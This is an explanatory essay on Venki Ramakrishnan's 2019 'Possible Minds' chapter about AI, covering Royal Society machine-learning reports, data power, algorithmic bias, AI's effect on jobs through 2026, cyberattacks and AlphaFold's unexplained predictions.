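# Venki Ramakrishnan on whether computers will become our overlords

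## Ramakrishnan's career and the Royal Society's work on machine learning

In his essay "Will Computers Become Our Overlords?" (2019), the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan writes that computers have in a sense already taken over, because people can no longer do much without them. He says he does not know whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make humans subservient, obsolete or better off.

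The essay is one of twenty-five in *Possible Minds*, the literary agent John Brockman's anthology on AI. Ramakrishnan's two main worries are dependence and a loss of understanding. Dependence is a loss of control in which people cannot act without computers or against those who own them. Loss of understanding means that scientists accept results from machines without knowing how the machines reached them. He says less about takeover, in which machines pursue their own goals and people cannot stop them, and he thinks the excitement about machines that think like humans "smacks of science fiction".

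The book's manuscript, which still carried the working title *Deep Thinking*, is online because the US House Oversight Committee released it among other documents. Epstein Exposed, which hosts it as *Deep Thinking* (2025), notes that it contains no concrete allegations. The printed book's wording may differ in places.

### From physics to the ribosome

Ramakrishnan came to biology from physics. His doctorate, from Ohio University in 1976, was a theoretical study of how a crystal, potassium dihydrogen phosphate, becomes ferroelectric (acquires a spontaneous electric polarisation). He then spent two years as a graduate student in biology at the University of California, San Diego. As a postdoctoral fellow at Yale he began work on the ribosome, the large molecular machine in every cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. He applied to about fifty American universities for a faculty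 job without success, so he continued his ribosome research as a staff scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory from 1983 to 1995. After four years at the University of Utah he moved to the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England.

A ribosome has a large and a small subunit, and his group worked on the small one. In 1999 they published its structure at a resolution of 5.5 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), which shows the overall folds but not the atoms. In 2000 they published the complete molecular structure, along with structures of the subunit bound to several antibiotics. He shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Thomas Steitz and Ada Yonath for work on the structure and function of the ribosome.

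Ramakrishnan has relied on computers for his whole working life, though his career does not make him an authority on AI. Brockman writes in Epstein Exposed's manuscript that the ribosome work would have been impossible without powerful computers. Ramakrishnan also speaks warmly of what the internet did for science. He told Brockman that when he was growing up in India, a book might arrive six months or a year after it came out in the West, and journals came months late by surface mail. Indian scientists can now get the same material with a click.

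Ramakrishnan was president of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, from 1 December 2015 to 30 November 2020. Brexit occupied much of his term, and COVID-19 the end of it. Machine learning also became a public issue in those years, and the Society did a good deal of work on it.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Much of the essay depends on a change in how people get computers to do things. In the older approach, a programmer wrote rules and the machine followed them. Ramakrishnan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote the experience and advice of top grandmasters into the program, and the machine added speed, memory and freedom from slips. Nobody could have predicted every move, but people understood the rules that produced them. Ramakrishnan recalls an article that credited the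 win to hundreds of programmers playing against one man.

In machine learning, programmers no longer write most of the rules by hand. They set a task and supply data, and the computer derives its own rules from them. Ramakrishnan has in mind deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result to the layer above. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the examples. What the network has learned is stored as a very long list of numbers that no programmer chose and that does not read as a set of reasons. Such a system is called a black box because people can see its outputs but cannot follow the reasons for them.

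In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) explains that the main difficulty is delay: the reward often comes only after a long run of decisions, so the method has to determine which of them were good. Ramakrishnan describes reinforcement learning a bit loosely, as a way for the computer to find out which variables matter for reaching a goal and how heavily to weight them. That description would fit most machine learning, but reinforcement learning differs from other kinds in its use of rewards.

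Ramakrishnan's main example is Go, a board game in which it is very hard to calculate who is ahead. Strong players seemed to rely on intuition, and until a few years before the essay people thought the game was beyond AI. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 and that later built the protein-structure system AlphaFold, trained its program AlphaGo on thousands of high-level human games and then on millions of games against itself. AlphaGo beat the top human players. The company then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and became stronger than the version that had started from human games. Ramakrishnan remarks that it was as though the humans had been holding the computer back. AlphaZero, a chess program trained from scratch with the same method, needed less than twenty-four hours to beat the best conventional chess programs, which were already better than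 any human.

"From scratch" needs a small qualification, because DeepMind's programmers still gave these systems the rules of the game and wrote the procedure that searches ahead through possible moves. Board games also have a perfectly clear reward, a win or a loss, which few other things in life have. But Ramakrishnan's main contrast holds, since AlphaZero learned how to evaluate positions through self-play, while Deep Blue's criteria came largely from people.

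### The machine learning report of 2017

The Royal Society launched its machine learning project in November 2015, a month before Ramakrishnan took office, so he inherited it. Its main product was the report *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example*, published on 25 April 2017. Peter Donnelly, an Oxford professor of statistical science, chaired the working group. The thirteen other members included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the law professor Roger Brownsword, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Ramakrishnan was not a member and did not write the report. The Society's Council approved it after outside referees had reviewed it, and since the president chairs the Council, he presumably read it and was content with it.

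Three academic members of the Royal Society's machine learning working group took posts in industry while the project was running: Yee-Whye Teh at DeepMind, Neil Lawrence at Amazon and Zoubin Ghahramani at Uber. Members served as individuals and had to declare conflicts of interest, and there is no sign of anything improper. Still, the three moves fit Ramakrishnan's complaint in his essay that the dominant companies have the money to hire the most talented people and grow more powerful as a result.

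The Society also commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to survey public opinion on machine learning. For the resulting report, *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), interviewers questioned 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain between 22 January and 8 February 2016. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it, but 89% had heard of at least one of eight applications, such as computers that recognise speech. Overall, 29% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thought the reverse, and 36% thought they were equal. Ipsos MORI acknowledges that these were first reactions from people most of whom had just heard a two-sentence explanation of the subject.

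The answers for particular uses are more informative because they vary widely. Facial recognition for catching criminals did best, with 61% seeing more benefit than risk and 15% seeing more risk. The figures were 27% and 45% for driverless vehicles, and 22% and 48% for military robots that make their own decisions. Ramakrishnan shares the public's fear of these robots, but he is much more optimistic about driverless cars, which he expects to make travel safer on average.

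Ipsos MORI then ran longer discussions. In March 2016 one group in London and another in Birmingham each met on a Friday evening and all day Saturday, and shorter evening groups met in Oxford and Huddersfield. Participants discussed cases from health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. They feared that the technology might harm them, replace them, make their interactions less human or narrow their choices. They also kept raising employment, which the facilitators had not planned to bring up.

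Participants varied in how much they trusted the technology. "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot," said someone in Birmingham. An Oxford group accepted that an algorithm might decide on mortgages but insisted that it must give rejected applicants a reason. Another person in Birmingham worried that a glitch could turn down lots of people without anyone noticing. Most participants had never come across the term machine learning, yet they raised the black-box problem within a couple of sessions.

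Most of the Royal Society working group's recommendations were about preparing Britain to use machine learning. The group asked the government to release more public data in machine-readable form and to consider paying for masters courses in machine learning. It wanted schools to teach the subject's key concepts within five years, and the government to give the subject priority when allocating new doctoral places. The group thought it "not appropriate" to set up governance for machine learning as such, and preferred to leave problems to each sector's rules, alongside a new framework for data.

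Two further recommendations come closer to Ramakrishnan's concerns. The group urged funders to support research that bears on public trust, and put interpretability (making a system's reasons understandable to people) first in a list that also included robustness, privacy and fairness. The Society later returned to interpretability in a briefing on explainable AI. The group also said that society must think urgently about how the benefits could be shared. Even so, the report is mostly about opportunity and contains little of the essay's alarm.

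### Data governance and work

The framework for data was already in hand. On 29 June 2017, in the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), the Society announced a joint report with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. The plant biologist Ottoline Leyser and the law professor Genevra Richardson co-chaired the review. Their overarching principle was that systems for governing data should promote human flourishing. Under it they put four more specific ones:

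- protect individual and collective rights and interests;
- make trade-offs openly, accountably and inclusively;
- look for good practice and learn from failures as well as successes;
- strengthen existing democratic governance.

They also proposed an independent body to oversee the whole field. It would set standards, spot gaps and guide existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, rather than replace them.

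In his essay, Ramakrishnan differs from the machine learning group on one point by suggesting that individuals should own their data. The group had cautioned against thinking in terms of "my data", because much of the value of data comes from combining it.

For the Royal Society and British Academy's next joint project, *The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, Crafts, Ghahramani and colleagues (2018) drew on two expert workshops and a literature review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which collected more than 160 documents from 2000 onwards and read 47 in detail. The authors saw a consensus forming that 10–30% of UK jobs were highly automatable, but warned that nobody could say precisely which jobs would go or how many new ones would appear. They thought both "the end of work" and business as usual unlikely. They concluded from history that new technology makes whole populations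 richer in the long run, but that some people, usually those with lower pay and fewer qualifications, can do badly for a good while first. They therefore feared that inequality would widen, at least in the short term.

That is much milder than the essay, in which Ramakrishnan expects a large fraction of white-collar jobs to disappear. The review has aged less well on the technology. It describes AI as best suited to "routine" tasks and puts human-level or "general" AI "some time" off, without saying how long. The short summary, the Royal Society and British Academy's *The impact of AI on work* (2018), makes one concrete proposal for education. It argues that nobody knows what work will look like in a few decades, so the UK should teach a broader range of subjects after the age of 16.

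The Society took up two of the working group's requests itself. The data governance review answered one, and the review of work addressed the question of who benefits. The government responded most clearly to the idea of a stewardship body. The British Academy's *Data governance* records a seminar on 16 October 2017 about priorities for data governance. On 22 November, as the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management* reports, the government used its budget statement to announce a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The timing is consistent with the academies having prompted the announcement, but doesn't prove that they did. The centre also matched Leyser and Richardson's proposal only loosely. They had wanted an independent steward for all uses of data, while the government described its centre as a way to enable safe and ethical innovation in AI.

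Ramakrishnan hardly appears in any of this. Donnelly spoke for the machine learning report in *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), an announcement carried by his own institute, the Centre for Human Genetics. Leyser and Richardson spoke for the data report, as did Antony Walker of the industry body techUK, who wanted to be sure that people keep "full control" over intelligent machines. The recommendations are those of the groups that wrote them, so the essay is the place to look for Ramakrishnan's own opinions on AI in these years.

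### How *Possible Minds* came about

Brockman's starting point was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of automatic, self-regulating control. In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned about commercial exploitation and other unforeseen effects of the new technologies of control. Brockman owned a first edition but did not read it until the spring of 2016, when he was shocked by how much of the present Wiener had foreseen.

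That September he gathered some of the future contributors at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut. Dinners and discussions followed in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, along with a public event at London's City Hall. He then commissioned the essays and let each writer decide whether to discuss Wiener. He asked them to consider the parable of the blind men and the elephant, so he presumably didn't expect them to agree.

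The twenty-five disagreed about the danger of takeover. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark took it very seriously, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw things very differently. Ramakrishnan doesn't fit neatly into either group. He never mentions Wiener, but his views are closer to Wiener's than those of some who do. In Brockman's introduction, the historian George Dyson says Wiener knew the danger was not that machines would become more like humans but that people would be treated like machines. Ramakrishnan shows a similar concern when he complains about airline computers and data-hungry companies.

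A conference followed the book, with two and a half days of talks in Morris, Connecticut. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, on Brockman's website, lists Ramakrishnan as one of five people "in absentia" but opens with a three-sentence introduction under his name. He writes that the field is changing too fast for anyone to foresee the next breakthroughs or how they will transform society. He therefore wants specialists and broader thinkers to meet regularly to discuss where the field stands and what society should avoid.

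The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was also absent, sent in a sharper version of the same point. He wrote that claims about what AI "cannot do" are out of date almost before anyone makes them, and that nobody has defended them as claims about the next thirty years. Ramakrishnan had made a rather similar claim in his essay, calling machines "unlikely to be a replacement for human thought".

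## Losing control to computers: data, work and war

When Ramakrishnan writes that computers have "already taken over", he means that we depend on them. An airline's booking system isn't clever and has no goals of its own, but passengers are stuck when it fails, and they usually have to accept new terms when its owner changes them.

### The British Airways failure

His example is a British Airways computer failure at Heathrow. The planes, pilots and passengers were all there, and air-traffic control was working, but the airline's flights could not take off. He says only that this was "not so long ago", but he almost certainly means Saturday 27 May 2017. British Airways cancelled all its flights out of Heathrow and Gatwick that day, as Fortune (2017) reported, while thousands of people queued for hours and some planes sat on the runways. According to BTW Media, the airline later said it had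 cancelled more than 500 flights, and the usual estimate is that the failure affected about 75,000 passengers.

The failure began when an engineer disconnected a power supply at a data centre near Heathrow, according to Weiss and Katz (2017) in *British Airways*. The airline said the damage came when the power returned in a surge that overwhelmed the servers (Reuters, *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit*, 2017).

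This is a good example of dependence, since the machines involved had no real intelligence. But it has little to do with AI, or even with computers in particular. The servers depended on electricity, and people have depended on electricity for a century without saying that power stations control them. Computers are different because they also collect information about their users, and in practice that information belongs to whoever runs the machines. Most of Ramakrishnan's argument is about this.

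### Data and the power it brings

He makes the argument in several places, and in order it goes roughly like this:

1. Individuals can't resist the convenience of AI, and companies and governments can't resist the advantage it gives them over rivals.
2. As people use these systems, they hand over data about themselves to a few large companies and to governments.
3. The companies use the data to influence what people buy and believe. They use the money to hire the best researchers and to fight off regulation.
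4. People therefore can neither do without the systems nor restrain the owners.

The claim about resistance is too strong. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which 25.0% of business establishments were using AI, so three-quarters were still operating without it. The figure was above 60% for computing and publishing firms, while growth in adoption had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Ramakrishnan could fairly answer that competitive pressure takes time to build, and that it affects businesses first where rivals have already adopted the technology.

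He also moves rather quickly from data to power. He quotes the journalist John Lanchester's remark that if something is free, you are the product, and says that the real customers of Gmail and Facebook are those who pay to influence their users. This describes the business correctly, but it doesn't show how much influence the customers get. An advertiser who can predict that someone will buy a tent has not necessarily made them buy it. The companies also have a source of power that doesn't depend on persuasion, because a person who keeps all their letters, photographs and contacts with one firm will find it hard to leave, however badly the firm behaves.

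To address that problem, Ramakrishnan proposes that individuals own their data and control access to it. Firms could use the data but not own it. People could then take their data to a company with better service, which would encourage competition.

One objection is that data about one person is often also data about others. Anyone who gives their genome to a testing company also gives away half of each parent's. An email involves at least two people, and it is hard to say which of them owns it. Machine learning makes this worse, because a company can train a model on data from people who agreed to share it, then use the model to guess the habits of people who refused. If most people who buy certain products have a certain illness, the company can guess that a customer has it from what they bought.

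The other main objection comes from Ramakrishnan's own premises. If people can't resist convenience, they will sign over access to their data for the next free service, just as they gave it away for the last one. Owning the data might even make things worse, since they could then sell it permanently. A law could forbid some sales or let large groups of people bargain together, but then the rules would protect people more than ownership did. Ownership also would not help much against a government with the legal power to demand the data.

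The proposal to let people move their data is more promising, and it doesn't require them to own it. Since 2018, the European Union has given people a right to transfer some of their data between services. This has not produced the competition Ramakrishnan hoped for, though the right is fairly narrow, and moving photographs to a new service is no use to people whose friends stay on the old one.

### Bias in loans and recommendations

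Ramakrishnan's second complaint about data is that computers will copy the prejudices in it. He imagines a supposedly neutral system for predicting loan risk that concludes people are more likely to default merely because they belong to a minority group.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A bank has 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups. In both groups, 5% of higher-income borrowers and 20% of lower-income borrowers defaulted, so group membership doesn't help predict who defaults once income is known.

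| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-income borrowers | 800 | 300 |
| Lower-income borrowers | 200 | 700 |
| Defaults | 40 + 40 = 80 | 15 + 140 = 155 |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 15.5% |

If the system has data on each applicant's group but not their income, it uses group as a poor proxy for income. If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will accept everybody in group A, including the lower-income people whose real risk is 20%, and refuse everybody in group B, including the higher-income people whose real risk is 5%.

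Giving the system the applicants' incomes would fix this. Deleting the column for group membership may not work, because the system can often infer the group from other data, such as a postcode. Ramakrishnan accepts that people could correct an obvious case like this one, but he worries more about biases that nobody notices. Suppose the bank's staff used to allow late payers in group A an extra month but recorded those in group B as defaulters immediately. The records would be wrong at every level of income, so adding income would not correct them. The bank would also never discover the error, because the people it refuses don't get a chance to repay.

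He also worries about recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. These are sometimes laughable, he says, but as they improve they will reinforce people's likes and prejudices, and people may miss the chance encounter that would have changed their minds. He thinks social media has already widened political divides in this way. The worry is reasonable, but it depends on what the company rewards the system for. A system rewarded for the next click will probably offer more of the same. A company could instead train one to find things that people didn't know they would like, and more data would then make its recommendations more varied. Ramakrishnan offers no evidence on which kind of system is more common.

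### Jobs

Ramakrishnan expects accountants, financial analysts, stockbrokers, travel agents and many lawyers and doctors to lose their jobs to machine learning. Computers had already eliminated many blue-collar jobs when he wrote, but people had thought office work was safe.

Ramakrishnan cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would let society meet all its needs with a fifteen-hour working week. Productivity rose, but the working week did not become that short. Ramakrishnan follows the anthropologist David Graeber, who said the economy had instead filled up with "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them may think pointless. Ramakrishnan's examples include corporate law, public relations and the administration of universities and hospitals.

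This history casts some doubt on his prediction. If the economy created more office jobs in response to decades of automation, it might do so again. He knows this objection and replies that new jobs may not be fulfilling and may come too late for the people who need them. He says that most people had to wait almost a century to be better off after the first industrial revolution, and most of them couldn't object by voting. Today's voters may be less patient. These are good replies, but they shift his argument from whether there will be enough jobs towards the quality of those jobs and the pain of the transition.

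Law and finance are among both the jobs Ramakrishnan thinks will disappear and the jobs he thinks are pointless. But if employers have kept people in useless jobs for decades, they may keep them there even when a machine could do the work more cheaply.

One answer to job losses that Ramakrishnan considers is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. He doubts that it is compatible with market economies, which depend on growing consumer demand. This objection is odd, because a basic income would let people without wages keep buying things. The cost is a more obvious problem. He also doubts that a basic income would be enough, because many people need meaningful work for their dignity, so he suggests spending the wealth from automation on paid jobs in the arts, music and social work.

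By late 2026 there had been no general collapse in employment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But unemployment fell only because some 178,000 people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs on balance, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist Rainey quotes still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", on the grounds that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

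Lichtenberg reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) gives the bank's forecast that AI could displace 15 million American jobs, a little over 9% of the total. That puts the total at about 165 million jobs, so the layoffs amount to roughly one job in 800.

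The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway. The monthly numbers vary widely too. According to Lichtenberg, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. As of June, Goldman separately estimated that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

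The largest gain in jobs has been in construction, which Ramakrishnan didn't mention. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. So far, AI's measurable addition to construction jobs is larger than the visible loss of office jobs, but many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

AI has harmed employment in some occupations, and Goldman names marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The harm to graphic design counts against Ramakrishnan's hope of moving displaced people into creative work. Young people seem to have trouble entering the affected occupations. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than it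 would otherwise be. Older people have more trouble returning to work after a layoff. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over have done worst among those who lost their jobs. Ramakrishnan asks what comes next for a forty-year-old taxi or truck driver. He seems to have been right to worry about people of that age, though most of those affected are not drivers.

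There is no sign yet of Keynes's short week. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions an analysis by the software company ActivTrak in which people who used AI at work worked 90 minutes more a day than people who didn't. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't prove that AI lengthened anyone's day.

Ramakrishnan gave no date for his prediction, so low unemployment in 2026 can't refute it. Only a quarter of workplaces use AI, so most of the effect may still be to come. But no profession on his list has disappeared, and the job losses so far seem to come more from fewer openings than from mass dismissals.

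### Companies against governments

Ramakrishnan suggests that most governments may already be powerless against the combined influence of a few multinational companies. He also says that governments know things about their citizens that Orwell could not have imagined. Both could be true, since a government that is bad at regulating companies may still be very good at watching people.

In 2026 the United States government showed fairly clearly that it had power over one AI company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. Anthropic sued in two federal courts.

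On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would work when needed. In a parallel case that summer, however, a judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

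The Washington ruling is strong evidence that the American government isn't powerless, but Ramakrishnan wrote "most governments". The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic because it is an enormous customer with other suppliers to choose from. A small country has much less leverage. The case also had nothing to do with regulating data, where he thinks companies will use their influence.

The ruling supports Ramakrishnan in another way. The court worried mainly that an army that depends on a company's model also depends on the company's decisions about what the model will refuse to do. He would hardly find the result comforting, because the company was resisting two uses of AI that he also fears, government surveillance and autonomous weapons.

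### War in cyberspace

Ramakrishnan's main fear about military AI is that armed forces might build systems that act on live data without waiting for a person, because a person would be slower than the enemy. Each side would then have a reason to remove its own human checks, and the systems could start a catastrophic war. He thinks AI wars are much more likely to be fought in cyberspace than with conventional or nuclear weapons, because modern societies depend heavily on computer networks.

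On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine cheap AI models with software that security professionals built to test their clients' defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

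These attacks are not war, however. The NCSC says that the weaknesses involved are not new, and that AI mainly helps attackers find them faster and more cheaply. Its annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), adds that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' aims. Something closer to Ramakrishnan's picture may be coming, since NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack would exploit the same dependence that stranded the passengers at Heathrow, but deliberately and perhaps in many places at once.

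Ramakrishnan's contrast between cyberspace and conventional war is less convincing. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether the military could use Claude in an overseas operation that was already under way, so AI has a role in conventional war too. The two kinds of warfare will probably grow together.

The NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly every attack it has seen, and that current attack tools generate enough network activity to be easy to detect. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

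## Losing understanding: scientific results that no one can explain

Airline failures and cyberattacks are practical problems. Ramakrishnan writes that what bothers him as a scientist is something else, "our potential loss of understanding". An experiment in his laboratory generates more than a terabyte of data a day, and programs boil this down until there is a result that a person can interpret. He is content with that as long as people designed the algorithms. Deep neural networks worry him, for roughly these reasons:

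1. Scientists grasp a computed result because people designed the algorithm that produced it.
2. A trained network reaches its conclusions by steps that nobody designed.
3. As data sets grow, scientists will have to rely on such networks.
4. When someone asks how they know a thing, they will therefore only be able to answer that the machine analysed the data and concluded it.

Ramakrishnan (2017) had made this argument two years earlier in a talk, *Soul of a Molecular Machine*, where he called the change "philosophically slightly different" from the usual way of doing science. In the essay he dropped the "slightly". The talk also explains why he thinks the change matters. People trust scientists, he says, because their competitors check each claim and don't let a bad one pass. Presumably competitors have less to check if nobody knows how a computer got from the data to the claim.

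Ramakrishnan does not distinguish here between knowing that a result is true, knowing why it is true, and knowing how the machine found it. People often know one of these without the others. Doctors knew for about seventy years that aspirin relieved pain before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making certain hormone-like chemicals.

People can also know how a computer reached a result without knowing why the result is true. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) reports an example that the physicist Anne L'Huillier gave at a meeting of Nobel laureates in the summer of 2026. Early in her field's history, atoms in intense laser light gave off bursts at much higher frequencies than anyone expected. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but in L'Huillier's view, physicists understood it only once they had a simplified model that let them picture what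 was happening.

People designed those simulations, so premise 1 is too strong. Knowing the algorithm helps scientists trust an answer and find mistakes in it, but they may still have to work out the explanation themselves.

### From X-ray spots to a ribosome

Ramakrishnan's own structures show what he is afraid of losing. They came from X-ray crystallography, and its mathematics is old and public.

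In a crystal, an enormous number of copies of a molecule sit in the same orientation. Their electrons scatter X-rays. The scattered waves cancel in most directions and reinforce each other in a few, so a detector records a pattern of spots. Three whole numbers, h, k and l, label each spot. Its brightness gives the size of the scattered wave, |F|. The density of electrons at any point in the crystal's repeating unit is then a sum over all the spots:

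ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ]

V is the volume of the repeating unit, and φ is the phase, which describes how far each wave's crests are shifted relative to the others. The detector records brightness but not phase, and the map cannot be calculated without the phases.

Ramakrishnan got around this problem with a technique called multiwavelength anomalous diffraction. Researchers put heavy atoms, such as osmium, into the crystal and tune the X-rays close to a wavelength that those atoms absorb. The heavy atoms' scattering then changes by a known amount, while the rest of the crystal scatters much as before. A program can use the resulting small changes in the spots to locate the heavy atoms, then estimate the phases from their positions. Ramakrishnan had tried the method on a smaller structure during a sabbatical in Cambridge. He told Levkanicova in *NSLive 2024* that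 it worked well enough that he thought it could solve a structure as large as the ribosome.

Once crystallographers have a map, they build a model of the atoms into it, and a program adjusts the model until the spots calculated from it match the measured ones. They keep a small share of the spots out of this fitting and test the model against them. In principle, a person could do every step with a pencil, though for a ribosome it would take many lifetimes.

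Known mathematics does not guarantee a sound result, however. Ramakrishnan says that nobody would use crystallography on the ribosome now, and compares his achievement to developing the Betamax. Structural biologists have moved to electron microscopy, in which a computer aligns and averages many noisy pictures of single molecules. His Cambridge colleague Richard Henderson famously warned in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy* (2013) that if a computer aligns a thousand images of pure noise to a photograph of Einstein, their average looks like Einstein. Every step of that procedure is well understood, yet the result is nonsense. But people could see what had gone wrong because they understood the procedure, which supports Ramakrishnan's view.

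Researchers also use machine learning in the experimental work. Daniela Rhodes, an emeritus scientist at the same laboratory, has used it since 2018, according to People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026). Researchers used to pick out the molecules in microscope images by hand, but computers can now identify millions of them.

### What AlphaFold does

AlphaFold skips the diffraction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of the chain. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, lined up against each other, and sometimes the known structures of a few relatives.

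The relatives are useful because they show which amino acids change together as proteins evolve. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with 48 blocks of layers that pass information back and forth between the lined-up sequences and a table of every pair of amino acids. Its designers also built in the constraint that the distances between any three points have to form a possible triangle. The network outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens.

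People designed much of AlphaFold, so Ramakrishnan's phrase "no idea exactly how" is accurate only because it includes "exactly". But the network learned how to weigh clues against each other by training on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had solved over half a century.

Its main test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Teams predict protein structures that experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives the system's median score as 92.4 out of 100, where the score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their correct positions. The contest's co-founder John Moult regards a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. The median was 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Jumper and colleagues put the typical error in the protein's backbone at 0.96 angstroms,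 less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 angstroms for the next best method.

Some of the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, so Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave it a protein whose structure his own group had failed to solve for almost a decade. AlphaFold's models let the group solve it. Crystallographers now often use predicted structures in this way, as a source of rough starting phases. The prediction comes from a black box, but they can check it using the old mathematics and the measured diffraction spots.

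AlphaFold also estimates its own reliability for each amino acid. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains how the score is calculated. It is based on the distances between pairs of atoms that are near each other in the real structure. The score is the average of the percentages of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 angstroms, so 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% would give a score of 82. A new protein has no known structure to compare with, so a small part of the network, trained on proteins with known structures, estimates the score. Above 90 counts as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. Jumper and colleagues tested the score on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 between the estimated accuracy and the real accuracy.

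This is a fairly good way of knowing that a structure is right. Rhodes's caution still applies: "it's still a prediction".

### Why a shape is not an explanation

AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein folds. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try one after another, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. *Folding Into Greatness*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, recounts that when DeepMind's team designed the version of AlphaFold that won CASP14, they stopped trying to work out the physics of folding and focused on predicting the final structure directly.

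Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network for each protein. The network settled on the shape of one protein within the first few layers but kept rearranging another, from the COVID-19 virus, nearly to the end. It starts with every amino acid at the same point and lets the chain break while it moves the pieces, which no real protein can do, so the intermediate structures don't show how a real protein folds. AlphaFold also depends on related protein sequences. Its accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 of them, while the protein itself folds just as well without any.

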